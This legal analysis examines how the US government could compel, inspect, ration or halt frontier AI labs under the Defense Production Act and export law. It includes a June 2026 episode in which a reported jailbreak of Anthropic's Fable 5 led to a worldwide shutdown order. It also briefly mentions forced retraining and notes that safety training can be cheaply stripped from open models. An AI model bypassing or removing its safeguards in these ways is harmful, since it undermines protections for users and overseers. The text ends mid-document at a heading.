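Priority would be more useful if the government wanted a model that the lab had not released and was using in its own research. The lab could argue that such a model is not a product, because it has no price, terms of sale or customers, and that it clearly falls under the ground for refusing orders for items a company makes only for itself. Commerce could withdraw that ground. The government would then rely on the word "capable" in the Act, arguing that a lab that runs a model for its own researchers is plainly capable of running it for the Pentagon. This seems a fairly strong argument for access.

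A large enough rated order might also slow the lab's research. The Act gives a defense contract priority over the lab's other contracts, and training runs are not contracts. But the regulation requires companies to schedule their operations to meet the delivery dates on rated orders. If the Pentagon ordered so much use of a model that the lab needed chips from research to deliver it, the research would have to wait. If an order were written to slow research, a judge might ask whether the Pentagon needed what it had bought.

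### The same model without the contract's limits

In February the Pentagon most likely wanted the existing Claude model without the clauses that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Both sides would have started by asking whether Claude without those clauses was the same product.

The government would say that the Pentagon is ordering a product Anthropic already sells, because removing the usage restrictions does not change the model's weights, training or capabilities. On this view, the company's usage policy is just one of its "regularly established terms of sale." Anthropic could normally refuse a buyer who would not accept those terms, but the Commerce Department could direct it to accept the order.

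The government can also use the Act's allocation power. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and those words easily cover a condition that the military may use a service for any lawful purpose. This is probably the government's best argument about a lab's terms, because Congress expressly gave him the power to set conditions and put no obvious limit on it.

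Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of what it sells. No customer can buy Claude for mass surveillance, so Claude without that limit is a service the company does not perform. The rule against discrimination also supports Anthropic's position. It bars a company from giving the government worse terms than comparable customers, and Anthropic was offering the Pentagon terms that others had accepted. But Anthropic had earlier granted some government customers exceptions to its general usage policy, and a company that can vary its restrictions by contract has a harder time claiming that they are inseparable from the product.

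The lab's better argument may rest on the phrase "for the purpose of assuring such priority." Congress let the president compel a company to accept a contract so that defense work would come before other work. In February the Pentagon wanted to rewrite the terms, and its priority was not in dispute. A court that read the phrase strictly could hold that the president cannot compel acceptance in order to change contract terms. The phrase does not limit the president's power to allocate, though, which is in a separate clause.

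Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks that neither side's case is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein agrees but thinks that the breadth of the allocation language favors the government. That seems right as a reading of the text, but the government has hardly used the allocation power for seventy years, and nobody appears to have used it to strike a clause out of one company's contract. Judges who apply the major questions doctrine treat that kind of history as a reason to doubt that the power exists. They may be less suspicious here than in the tariff case, because the Act is openly a law for directing private industry, which is what the president would be using it to do.

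### A retrained model

Labs restrict the use of their models by contract, but they also train the models to refuse certain requests. A model could therefore refuse a military user even if the contract had no restrictions, so the government might order the lab to retrain it.

The Pentagon would then be ordering something that does not exist yet, and it is disputed whether the Act allows this. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security hold that the government can force a company to accept a contract for a product it does not ordinarily make. Baker finds that the text does not go that far, and writes that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The regulation partly supports Baker, since by default a company may refuse an order for an item it does not supply.

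The government would have three replies. First, Section 4511 requires only that a company be "capable" of performing the contract, and a frontier lab can retrain its own model. Second, the Act's definition of services includes work on the development of a critical technology item, which fits retraining well. Third, there is some precedent, because in March 2020 President Trump directed his health secretary to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the carmaker had never sold. But General Motors had already begun working with a ventilator company and did not contest the order, so no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

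The closest comparison in the courts is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on a phone belonging to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple objected that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and that nobody could be sure the software would stay confined to one phone. The FBI then found another way in and withdrew its request in late March, before any court had ruled on Apple's objections.

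In a Brooklyn drug case, a magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help the government extract data from a phone, even though the phone ran older software and Apple could already do this easily. The judge said the government was asking the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to ..." because Congress had considered what technology companies must do for investigators and had not imposed this duty.

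Rozenshtein thinks that the Apple cases are instructive but that the government would have a stronger case against a lab. The Defense Production Act exists to compel production, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps and confers no such power of its own. That difference weakens the Brooklyn ruling as a precedent. The San Bernardino dispute is a closer parallel because Apple objected to building something that defeated the purpose of its own product. Anthropic would object in the same way to training a version of Claude to help with work that the company refuses to support. It would also argue, as a separate constitutional claim, that the order compelled it to express values it rejects.

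A court would probably be more sceptical of forced retraining than of either lesser demand. Forced retraining would also be clumsy, because it needs the lab's own staff, whom Title I cannot bind, and officials might struggle to tell whether poor results came from lack of effort or from the difficulty of the work. The government could avoid these problems if it had the weights. Researchers have removed the safety training from openly released models with fairly little computing power, and the Pentagon's contractors could do the same to the lab's model.

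### Delivery of the weights

Title I does not mention requiring a lab to deliver a complete copy of its best model's weights for installation on government computers, and the February dispute never reached that stage.

The government would start with the Act's definition of materials, which covers products, items of supply and the technical information that goes with them. The weights are arguably all of these. The lab is capable of delivering them, since copying a file takes little effort. The government would pay for the copy, and the lab would keep using the original. Officials could add that the order would require only one more installation, since labs already put copies on other companies' machines. Amazon and Google both host Anthropic's models for their cloud customers, and Claude ran on classified military networks before the dispute began.

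The lab would reply that none of these arrangements is a sale. A cloud company that hosts a model may not open it up, retrain it or use it to build a competitor. The lab has never sold anyone the weights of its best model, so the order is for an item that it makes only for its own use. Commerce could withdraw the exemption for such items, but the lab could still argue from the statute, where its position is stronger than on contract terms. Priority means going first in a queue, and there is no queue for weights. Allocation usually means dividing up something scarce, like copper in 1951. Weights are not scarce in that way because copying them doesn't use them up, and the lab limits access to them mainly for secrecy and competitive reasons.

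The Act's history would help the lab more than any of this. Title II originally gave the president a separate power to requisition property. Congress renewed Title I in 1953 and let Title II expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The 1950 Congress evidently did not think the power to place orders included the power to take things, or it would not have written both. If Title I now allowed the government to demand a company's most valuable asset, the expiry of Title II would have achieved nothing. Frankfurter reasoned similarly in the steel case about the seizure power that Congress declined to grant in 1947.

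A court would probably decide whether the order was a supply contract or a taking by looking at what the government could do with its copy of the model. Companies routinely sell licensed software that runs on the customer's own computers. An order for a copy that the Pentagon could run for its own purposes, but could not alter, pass on or learn from, would resemble those sales. The government might win such a case, particularly against a lab that offered similar installations to banks or hospitals. An order that let officials retrain the model, study it and use it to develop its successors would give the government the lab's technical lead as well as its product. The government would find it very hard to describe that as supply, and the lab would claim that its property had been taken and that it was owed the full value.

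Even the stronger version would give the government a copy of the model that would soon be out of date. A contract could avoid this by requiring the lab to deliver each new version when it finishes training.

Timing would also matter more for a demand for the model's weights than for the other demands. Bullock expects that a lab facing a formal order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. That approach makes sense for a lab told to serve the Pentagon first or drop a clause from its contract, since a judge can reverse either one. Complying first would be a mistake for a lab ordered to deliver its weights, because government engineers could copy them and begin work before the judge ruled. The lab's lawyers would need to go to court before the delivery date. Its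 executives might have to risk prosecution in the meantime, but a judge who saw that the delivery was irreversible would have good reason to block it for a few days while the parties argued.

### Whether the Act is in force

Title I is a temporary power that Congress keeps renewing, so a president can use it only if it has not lapsed. As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, and it expires on December 11.

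Congress has extended the Act several times in quick succession. It lapsed in October and November 2025. In December 2025 the annual defense authorization act moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and Hegseth made the February threat under that extension. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, then replaced the September date with December 11, a change that many accounts leave out. The Senate had passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that it became law the next day.

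The Act was therefore in force when President Trump invoked it on October 22. He used its provisions on loans, purchases and subsidies to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traced a series of similar announcements, including $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal plants, to a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. These projects show that the administration is willing to use the Act, but none of them involved forcing a company to do anything, so they do not establish how far the administration can compel an unwilling supplier.

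Congress will probably renew the Act, though perhaps only for a few months. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described another stopgap spending bill as the most likely way to keep the government funded past December 11. The administration has reportedly suggested funding the government until March 31, while some Democrats prefer February. The September stopgap also extended the Act, and the next one could do the same if Congress includes the extension in the bill.

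If the Act lapsed, the government could no longer issue new orders to a lab under Title I. The protection from lawsuits has no expiry date, a separate priority power for energy supplies would continue, and contracts that companies had already entered into under the Act would remain binding. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, so it was not in force during the Gulf War. The military could still place priority orders under other laws, including the Selective Service Act, and could do so again in another lapse.

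In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit the president's use of the priority powers to addressing a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. As of August, the Senate had no counterpart bill. A president can declare a national emergency within hours, so the limit would not stop a determined one from giving orders to a lab. It would have made a difference in February, when Hegseth was relying on a contract dispute and no president had declared an emergency over AI.

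## Inspecting a lab and rationing its computing power

The government can also use the Defense Production Act to affect a lab without ordering it to supply anything. Section 705 lets officials demand information from the lab, and Title I lets them allocate the chips and cloud capacity it trains on. Section 708 lets competitors voluntarily make agreements, perhaps including a joint pause, that antitrust law might otherwise forbid.

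### Demands for information

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from any person or company "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." Officials can require reports, make a company keep records, question its staff under oath, and inspect its papers, premises and property. The information must be necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act, but the president has discretion to decide what meets that test. Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of how well American industry can support national defense. Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

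A subpoena to one lab could therefore go out quickly. A regulation covering every lab takes longer, because the U.S. Code gives the public at least 30 days to comment. An official who finds the circumstances urgent can issue a temporary regulation and take comments afterward. If a lab ignored a subpoena, the government could ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalty as under Title I. The House bill that would extend the Act to 2031 would, according to the Congressional Research Service, raise the fine from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still very little for a frontier lab.

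Officials have mostly used section 705 to survey defense-related industries, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Institute for Law & AI cites a study of information technology supply chains that ended in February 2022. The bureau had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what holds back industrial 3D printing, which Newsroom America reported under the heading of the Act.

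### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Developers had to tell the government about planned training runs, how they would reduce the hazards, and what red-teaming had found about dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not prescribe particular tests or require companies to report particular capabilities when they emerged. The Commerce Department announced on social media that the reporting had begun by January 29, 2024.

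Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether the Act allowed the order's reporting requirement. One objection was that the Act is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI considers that argument legally dubious, and it does seem weak here, because a duty to report leaves a company free to build what it likes. The institute was more troubled by the order's open-ended demand for reports in peacetime, because earlier surveys had recorded an industry at a single moment. President George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industry data in peacetime would intrude on the Americans who own and work in those businesses. No court appears to have settled the question before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

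A president could revive the rule, but in its old form it might miss a lab taking the lead in a takeoff. Its threshold was based on the number of calculations used in training, and a lab whose AI was discovering more efficient methods could pull ahead without a larger training run. The government could learn more by using a subpoena to ask how much of the lab's research its models now do, how much faster the work has become, and what its unreleased systems can do. Those questions fall well within a study of industrial capability, and the answers could give the government weeks of warning it would not otherwise have.

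### Whether "information" includes the weights

Weights are numbers in a file, so they are information in the everyday sense, and the file is arguably a record too. The section lets a company keep its original records where they are if it gives the government a certified true copy. This spares a manufacturer from shipping its ledgers, but it would not help a lab, because the government would want only a copy of the weights.

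The lab would have a good argument against handing over a model's weights. Officials would learn almost nothing about the model's abilities by reading the weights, because they would have to run it to see what it can do. Demanding the weights would therefore amount to demanding a working machine, and the Defense Production Act's inspection provision covers inspecting property, not taking it. Officials could ask to test the model on the lab's own servers, so a copy would hardly be "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act. The lab would add that Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953, so the president should not be able to take property by subpoena instead. A court would probably side with the lab on the weights. Testing on site is a closer question, because running a model goes further than looking at it.

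Section 705 leaves the lab's methods much more exposed than its weights. Experiment logs, training recipes and internal papers are plainly "records, and other writings," and officials can question researchers under oath about how the new system works. The researchers may bring lawyers and make a record of their testimony, but the section gives them no right to withhold trade secrets. Section 705 might therefore give the government more of the know-how behind a lab's lead in an AI takeoff than an order to supply the model would.

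If the lab asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what they obtain, and a willful breach carries the same penalty as defying a subpoena. The president can lift the protection by determining that secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defense. The rule limits disclosure but not the government's own use of the information. From 1953 to 1992, a separate clause barred officials from passing the records of the Korean War price-control office to most other federal agencies. Congress deleted it, and the remaining text does not mention sharing between agencies. The government could therefore argue that the Commerce Department may send a lab's training methods to the Pentagon. Passing them to a rival lab on a government project would surely be disclosure, and would require the president's determination.

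Officials would also need staff who could understand the information they collected. Section 703 lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay more. Section 710 allows a reserve of executives for defense emergencies, but the Institute for Law & AI found that the reserve had no active units.

### Security requirements

A foreign government that stole a lab's weights would have much of what Washington was trying to obtain or contain. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. Under Biden's order, the government asked developers how they protected their weights. Section 705 would also let inspectors visit the data center, but not order better security.

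The government would have to get binding security rules some other way. It could make them a condition of its contracts, including purchases and subsidies under Title III of the Act, but a lab can turn down that money. It could persuade labs to adopt common standards in a section 708 agreement. Or it could attach conditions to something a lab cannot do without, such as chips. The current administration has shown little interest in compelling labs. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that the June order on voluntary testing expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

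### Rationing chips and cloud capacity

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A lab's computing power involves all three, because chips are materials, rented cloud capacity is a service and a data center is a facility. The president can send an allocation order to a chip maker or cloud company without sending one to the lab.

If the Pentagon started its own AI project, officials could place large rated orders with cloud companies, which would have to serve the project ahead of the lab. If that freed too few machines, the Commerce Department could tell the companies to reserve a share of their capacity, or cap what any one customer may use. The Act's liability protection would prevent the lab from recovering damages from a cloud company for obeying, so the lab would have to sue the government instead.

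Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government that monopolized computing power in this way might impose a de facto ban on frontier training outside its own project, with much the same result as nationalization, but adds that the feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Commerce could allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, which could include security rules, or it could order companies that failed to meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute thought such an aggressive use unlikely, and no administration appears to have tried to allocate computing power to AI developers.

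How quickly this would hurt a lab depends on where its computing power comes from. An order allocating new chips would affect future deliveries, not installed chips, so it would do little during a takeoff that lasted weeks. An order to a cloud company could take effect much sooner. Google owns data centers and designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on outside suppliers, and officials would probably have to send the order to Google itself.

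A cap might also fail to slow the lab's research. A lab that lost a third of its computing power could turn away customers and keep its research going, since in a takeoff the research is worth more to it than sales. Officials would then have to cut very deeply or dictate what the lab did with its remaining machines, which would be a direct order about training.

Rationing chips across the whole market would also require the stricter finding that the Act demands for controls on the civilian market. The House bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would limit these controls to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days, though that limit would hardly matter in a takeoff.

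### The objection that the Act is for production

The argument that the Act exists to promote production is much stronger against a cutoff of computing power than against a reporting rule. The Institute for Law & AI points out that officials used the priority power during the coronavirus pandemic to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies made. Using the Act to make a company produce less would be a departure from that.

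The government could reply that every allocation deprives somebody. When officials rationed copper during the Korean War, civilian manufacturers went without so that weapons makers could have it. The allocation clause requires that an order promote the national defense, not that it raise total output. Government guidance also treats the power as available against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, and officials could argue that a dangerous model poses several of these threats at once.

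This reply works well if the government uses the computing power. A lab that lost its machines to a working Pentagon project would be in the same position as the manufacturer without copper, and its halt would be a side effect of defense production. If the machines stood idle, the government would have to argue that preventing a model from existing itself promotes the national defense. The Act's wording can be read that way, but a judge who applied the major questions doctrine would ask why nobody had relied on that reading since 1950. The judge might also ask whether a hastily created project could use all the capacity it had taken. The Act therefore gives the government a plausible way to direct computing power to its own work, but a much weaker basis for taking it only to stop a lab.

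### A pause by agreement

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic urged the top labs to consider a coordinated pause, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that within a week, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots had sued, arguing that rivals cannot legally agree to develop more slowly than they would under competition. They did not object to a company slowing down alone, or to the companies asking for an antitrust exemption. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,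 replied that the work could begin without one.

Section 708 already provides something close to a waiver, through a fairly slow procedure.

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. He can delegate the remaining work to a Senate-confirmed official.
2. The official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and obtains the attorney general's approval.
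3. The official chairs meetings with the companies after at least seven days' public notice. Both antitrust agencies take part, and someone keeps a verbatim transcript. The official can close a meeting on sensitive matters.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general publishes a finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably work.

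If the official has no procedural rules for such agreements, writing them adds at least a month. An approved agreement lasts five years and can be renewed, but the official or the attorney general can end it at any time. The companies then lose antitrust protection for anything they do after it ends.

To use this protection as a defense, a company must prove in court that it followed the rules and acted within the agreement. The defense fails if the government did not actively supervise. It covers only agreements that the president initiated, so it would not protect what the labs said to one another in September. A separate defense covers breaches of contract that result mainly from carrying out an agreement in an emergency. A lab that paused could use it if customers sued for breach of contract.

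The production objection is weakest for section 708 agreements. Until 2009, the section tied these agreements to preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity. Congress replaced those words with the general aim to "help provide for the national defense," although the old language survives in the section's title. The Institute for Law & AI's list of possible uses for the section includes an agreed pause, or an agreed pace for larger training runs.

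Officials turned to section 708 of the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in 2020 and 2026. *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) examined its part in the pandemic response, when officials wanted medical suppliers to coordinate. On June 11, 2026, President Trump made the required finding about munitions, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains, and delegated the power to Hegseth (*Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708*, Federal Register, 2026). According to The Washington Times (2026), officials described it as a way to bring defense companies together when doing so could otherwise violate antitrust law.

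Trump could make the same finding about AI without asking Congress. The antitrust protection would survive a lapse of the Act because Congress has made it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. But he has rejected the calls for regulation, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration scorned the companies' request for a broad exemption. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has also ruled out supporting one. The labs may not need an exemption for everything. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. A joint halt to training is much harder to defend under antitrust law than sharing safety research, because it limits what the companies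 offer their customers.

Even a willing president could not use section 708 to make a lab stop. The section has no penalty for declining to join a voluntary agreement, and the lab leading in a takeoff would have the most to lose by joining. If it stayed out, a pause among the others would increase its lead. Officials could use section 705 to find out what it was doing and could restrict any computing power it rented. But if it trained on its own machines, it could keep its weights and continue at the same pace unless the government found a law that let it give the lab a direct order.

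## Halting a model through export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a direct order in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Within hours the company had switched off its two most powerful models for every customer worldwide. The letter relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. Lawyers dispute whether that law also allows officials to take a commercial product off the American market, as they did in this case.

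### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover almost every item in the United States, with exceptions such as published information. Coverage alone does not oblige the owner to do anything. A company needs a license only when another part of the rules requires one, usually because the item is on a control list and is going to a particular country, or because of who will use it and for what.

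Sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, so a lab that copied a model's weights to a data center in Ireland would generally be exporting them. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which is treated as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), so the term includes an engineer on a work visa.

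A company "releases" technology when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions programmers write, but expressly leaves out object code, the compiled version a computer runs. Passing technology to a US person inside the United States is not an export.

### Letters that take effect at once

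Commerce normally imposes a new control by publishing a rule, which can take months. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for certain transactions. The letter takes effect on receipt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, often before publishing a broader restriction. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

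Few officials have to approve a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the June letter had needed no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, far more than the Defense Production Act allows. Executives who believe an "is informed" letter is unlawful therefore take a serious personal risk if they ignore it while waiting for a court to agree.

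### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company judged it too dangerous for public release and let only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies test it. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use, and Mythos 5, which it kept under tighter control.

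Within days, officials heard that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call."

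Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on June 12. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times republished its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a license for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

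Anthropic negotiated, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," and Fable 5 remained under the original order.

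On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Neither side has said publicly what that commitment involves.

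### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the administration's version of events. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after the company refused.

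Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company, the government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that would broadly unlock the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

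The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A demonstration can expose only trivial bugs and still prove that the safeguards limiting public access to Mythos's full abilities can be bypassed. How serious the danger is depends on whether the same method would have worked for serious attacks, and neither side has published anything that settles this. Anthropic's account is more specific and easier to check, though the company had an obvious interest in minimizing the flaw. Kessler said the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce. The government did not publish its assessment.

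The administration's conduct also gave grounds to suspect retaliation. It reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had been fighting Anthropic since February, publicly celebrated the order. These facts do not prove retaliation, since a real flaw in Fable would justify treating Fable differently, but a judge asked to accept an unexplained national security finding would notice them.

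### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick's letter cited a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, and a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817. The regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, targets the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus those of countries under tighter embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. The bureau may notify a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that such a service will obtain or use the item. Applicants for a license face a presumption of denial.

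A letter on this basis could plausibly have barred Anthropic from serving customers in China or Russia, but Lutnick's letter also covered a Canadian paralegal and a Japanese bank. The government's best defense is that a control limited to hostile countries might have stopped nobody, because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities and a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian. That is a better reason to require stronger checks on users than to read "specific exports" as every export to everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would exploit the models, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

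The statute at first looks more promising for the government. In section 4817, Congress told Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text, on FindLaw, expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export." Congress therefore approved the method Lutnick used.

But Section 4817 applies only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. In a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process, what evidence supported the military-intelligence finding, and what criteria would end the control. Unless officials can point to an earlier identification that covers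 models like these, the statute does not support Commerce's June letter. Section 4817 also requires Commerce to weigh which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology, and there is little sign that it did so, since the rule treated Canada like China. The section also bars controls on the informational materials that Congress exempted from emergency sanctions, and Anthropic's lawyers could argue that these include a chatbot's answers.

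### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Both provisions cover exports, re-exports and transfers, so the government can use neither if a customer who types a question into Fable and reads the reply has not received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses doubt that the customer has. The user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, and the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

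Commerce had also told industry for years that remote use was outside the rules. In 2009 the bureau advised that a company selling computing capacity over the internet is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," a passage the software trade group BSA (2023) later quoted to the bureau. In 2011 it found that cloud companies don't need deemed-export licenses for the foreign administrators who maintain their systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). A third opinion, in 2014, dealt with cloud software that customers use without downloading. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on all three opinions, which remain on the bureau's website.

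The House seems to have understood the law in the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to restricted American technology. The House would have had little need for the bill if Commerce already had that power. Its passage is stronger evidence than a bill stuck in committee, but it reflects the view of only one chamber, and government lawyers could argue that the House merely wanted to remove doubt.

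One possible government reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities this way, so Commerce could argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* counters with the rule on object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as a deemed export.

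A better argument is that the model's replies may themselves be controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote working attack code for a user abroad, Anthropic would plainly have released that code to a foreign recipient. This theory could support an order to block such answers. To support an order that also covered recipes and homework, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which is the factual point the two sides dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs.

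Commerce might also cite its rule on software license keys, though the rule fits Fable poorly. A company that needs a license to export a program also needs one to export the key that lets a customer use it. A login for Fable works somewhat like such a key, but the controls on a key depend on the controls on the program itself, and Anthropic's customers never receive the program.

*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic could have defended itself by invoking an exception for widely disseminated software. That defense would be hard to reconcile with the argument that customers never receive the model, because disseminating software means that people receive it.

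The legal case against the worldwide ban on remote use looks considerably stronger than the case for it. According to the wording Bloomberg quoted, Anthropic needed a license to export "the Mythos or Fable models." If remote use is not an export, the company could have obeyed the letter and still served nearly all its customers. But its executives would have risked prison by relying on that reading when officials evidently meant something broader. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only weeks before, at a valuation above $900 billion. The government could therefore stop the models that evening without a strong legal position.

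Commerce could also limit a future order to the model's weights. Such an order would have a stronger legal basis, because the weights are, in Rozenshtein's phrase, "the actual technology item itself." The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule before using export control law against Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead use the regulations' temporary category for newly important items to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

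### The lawsuit over Fable 5

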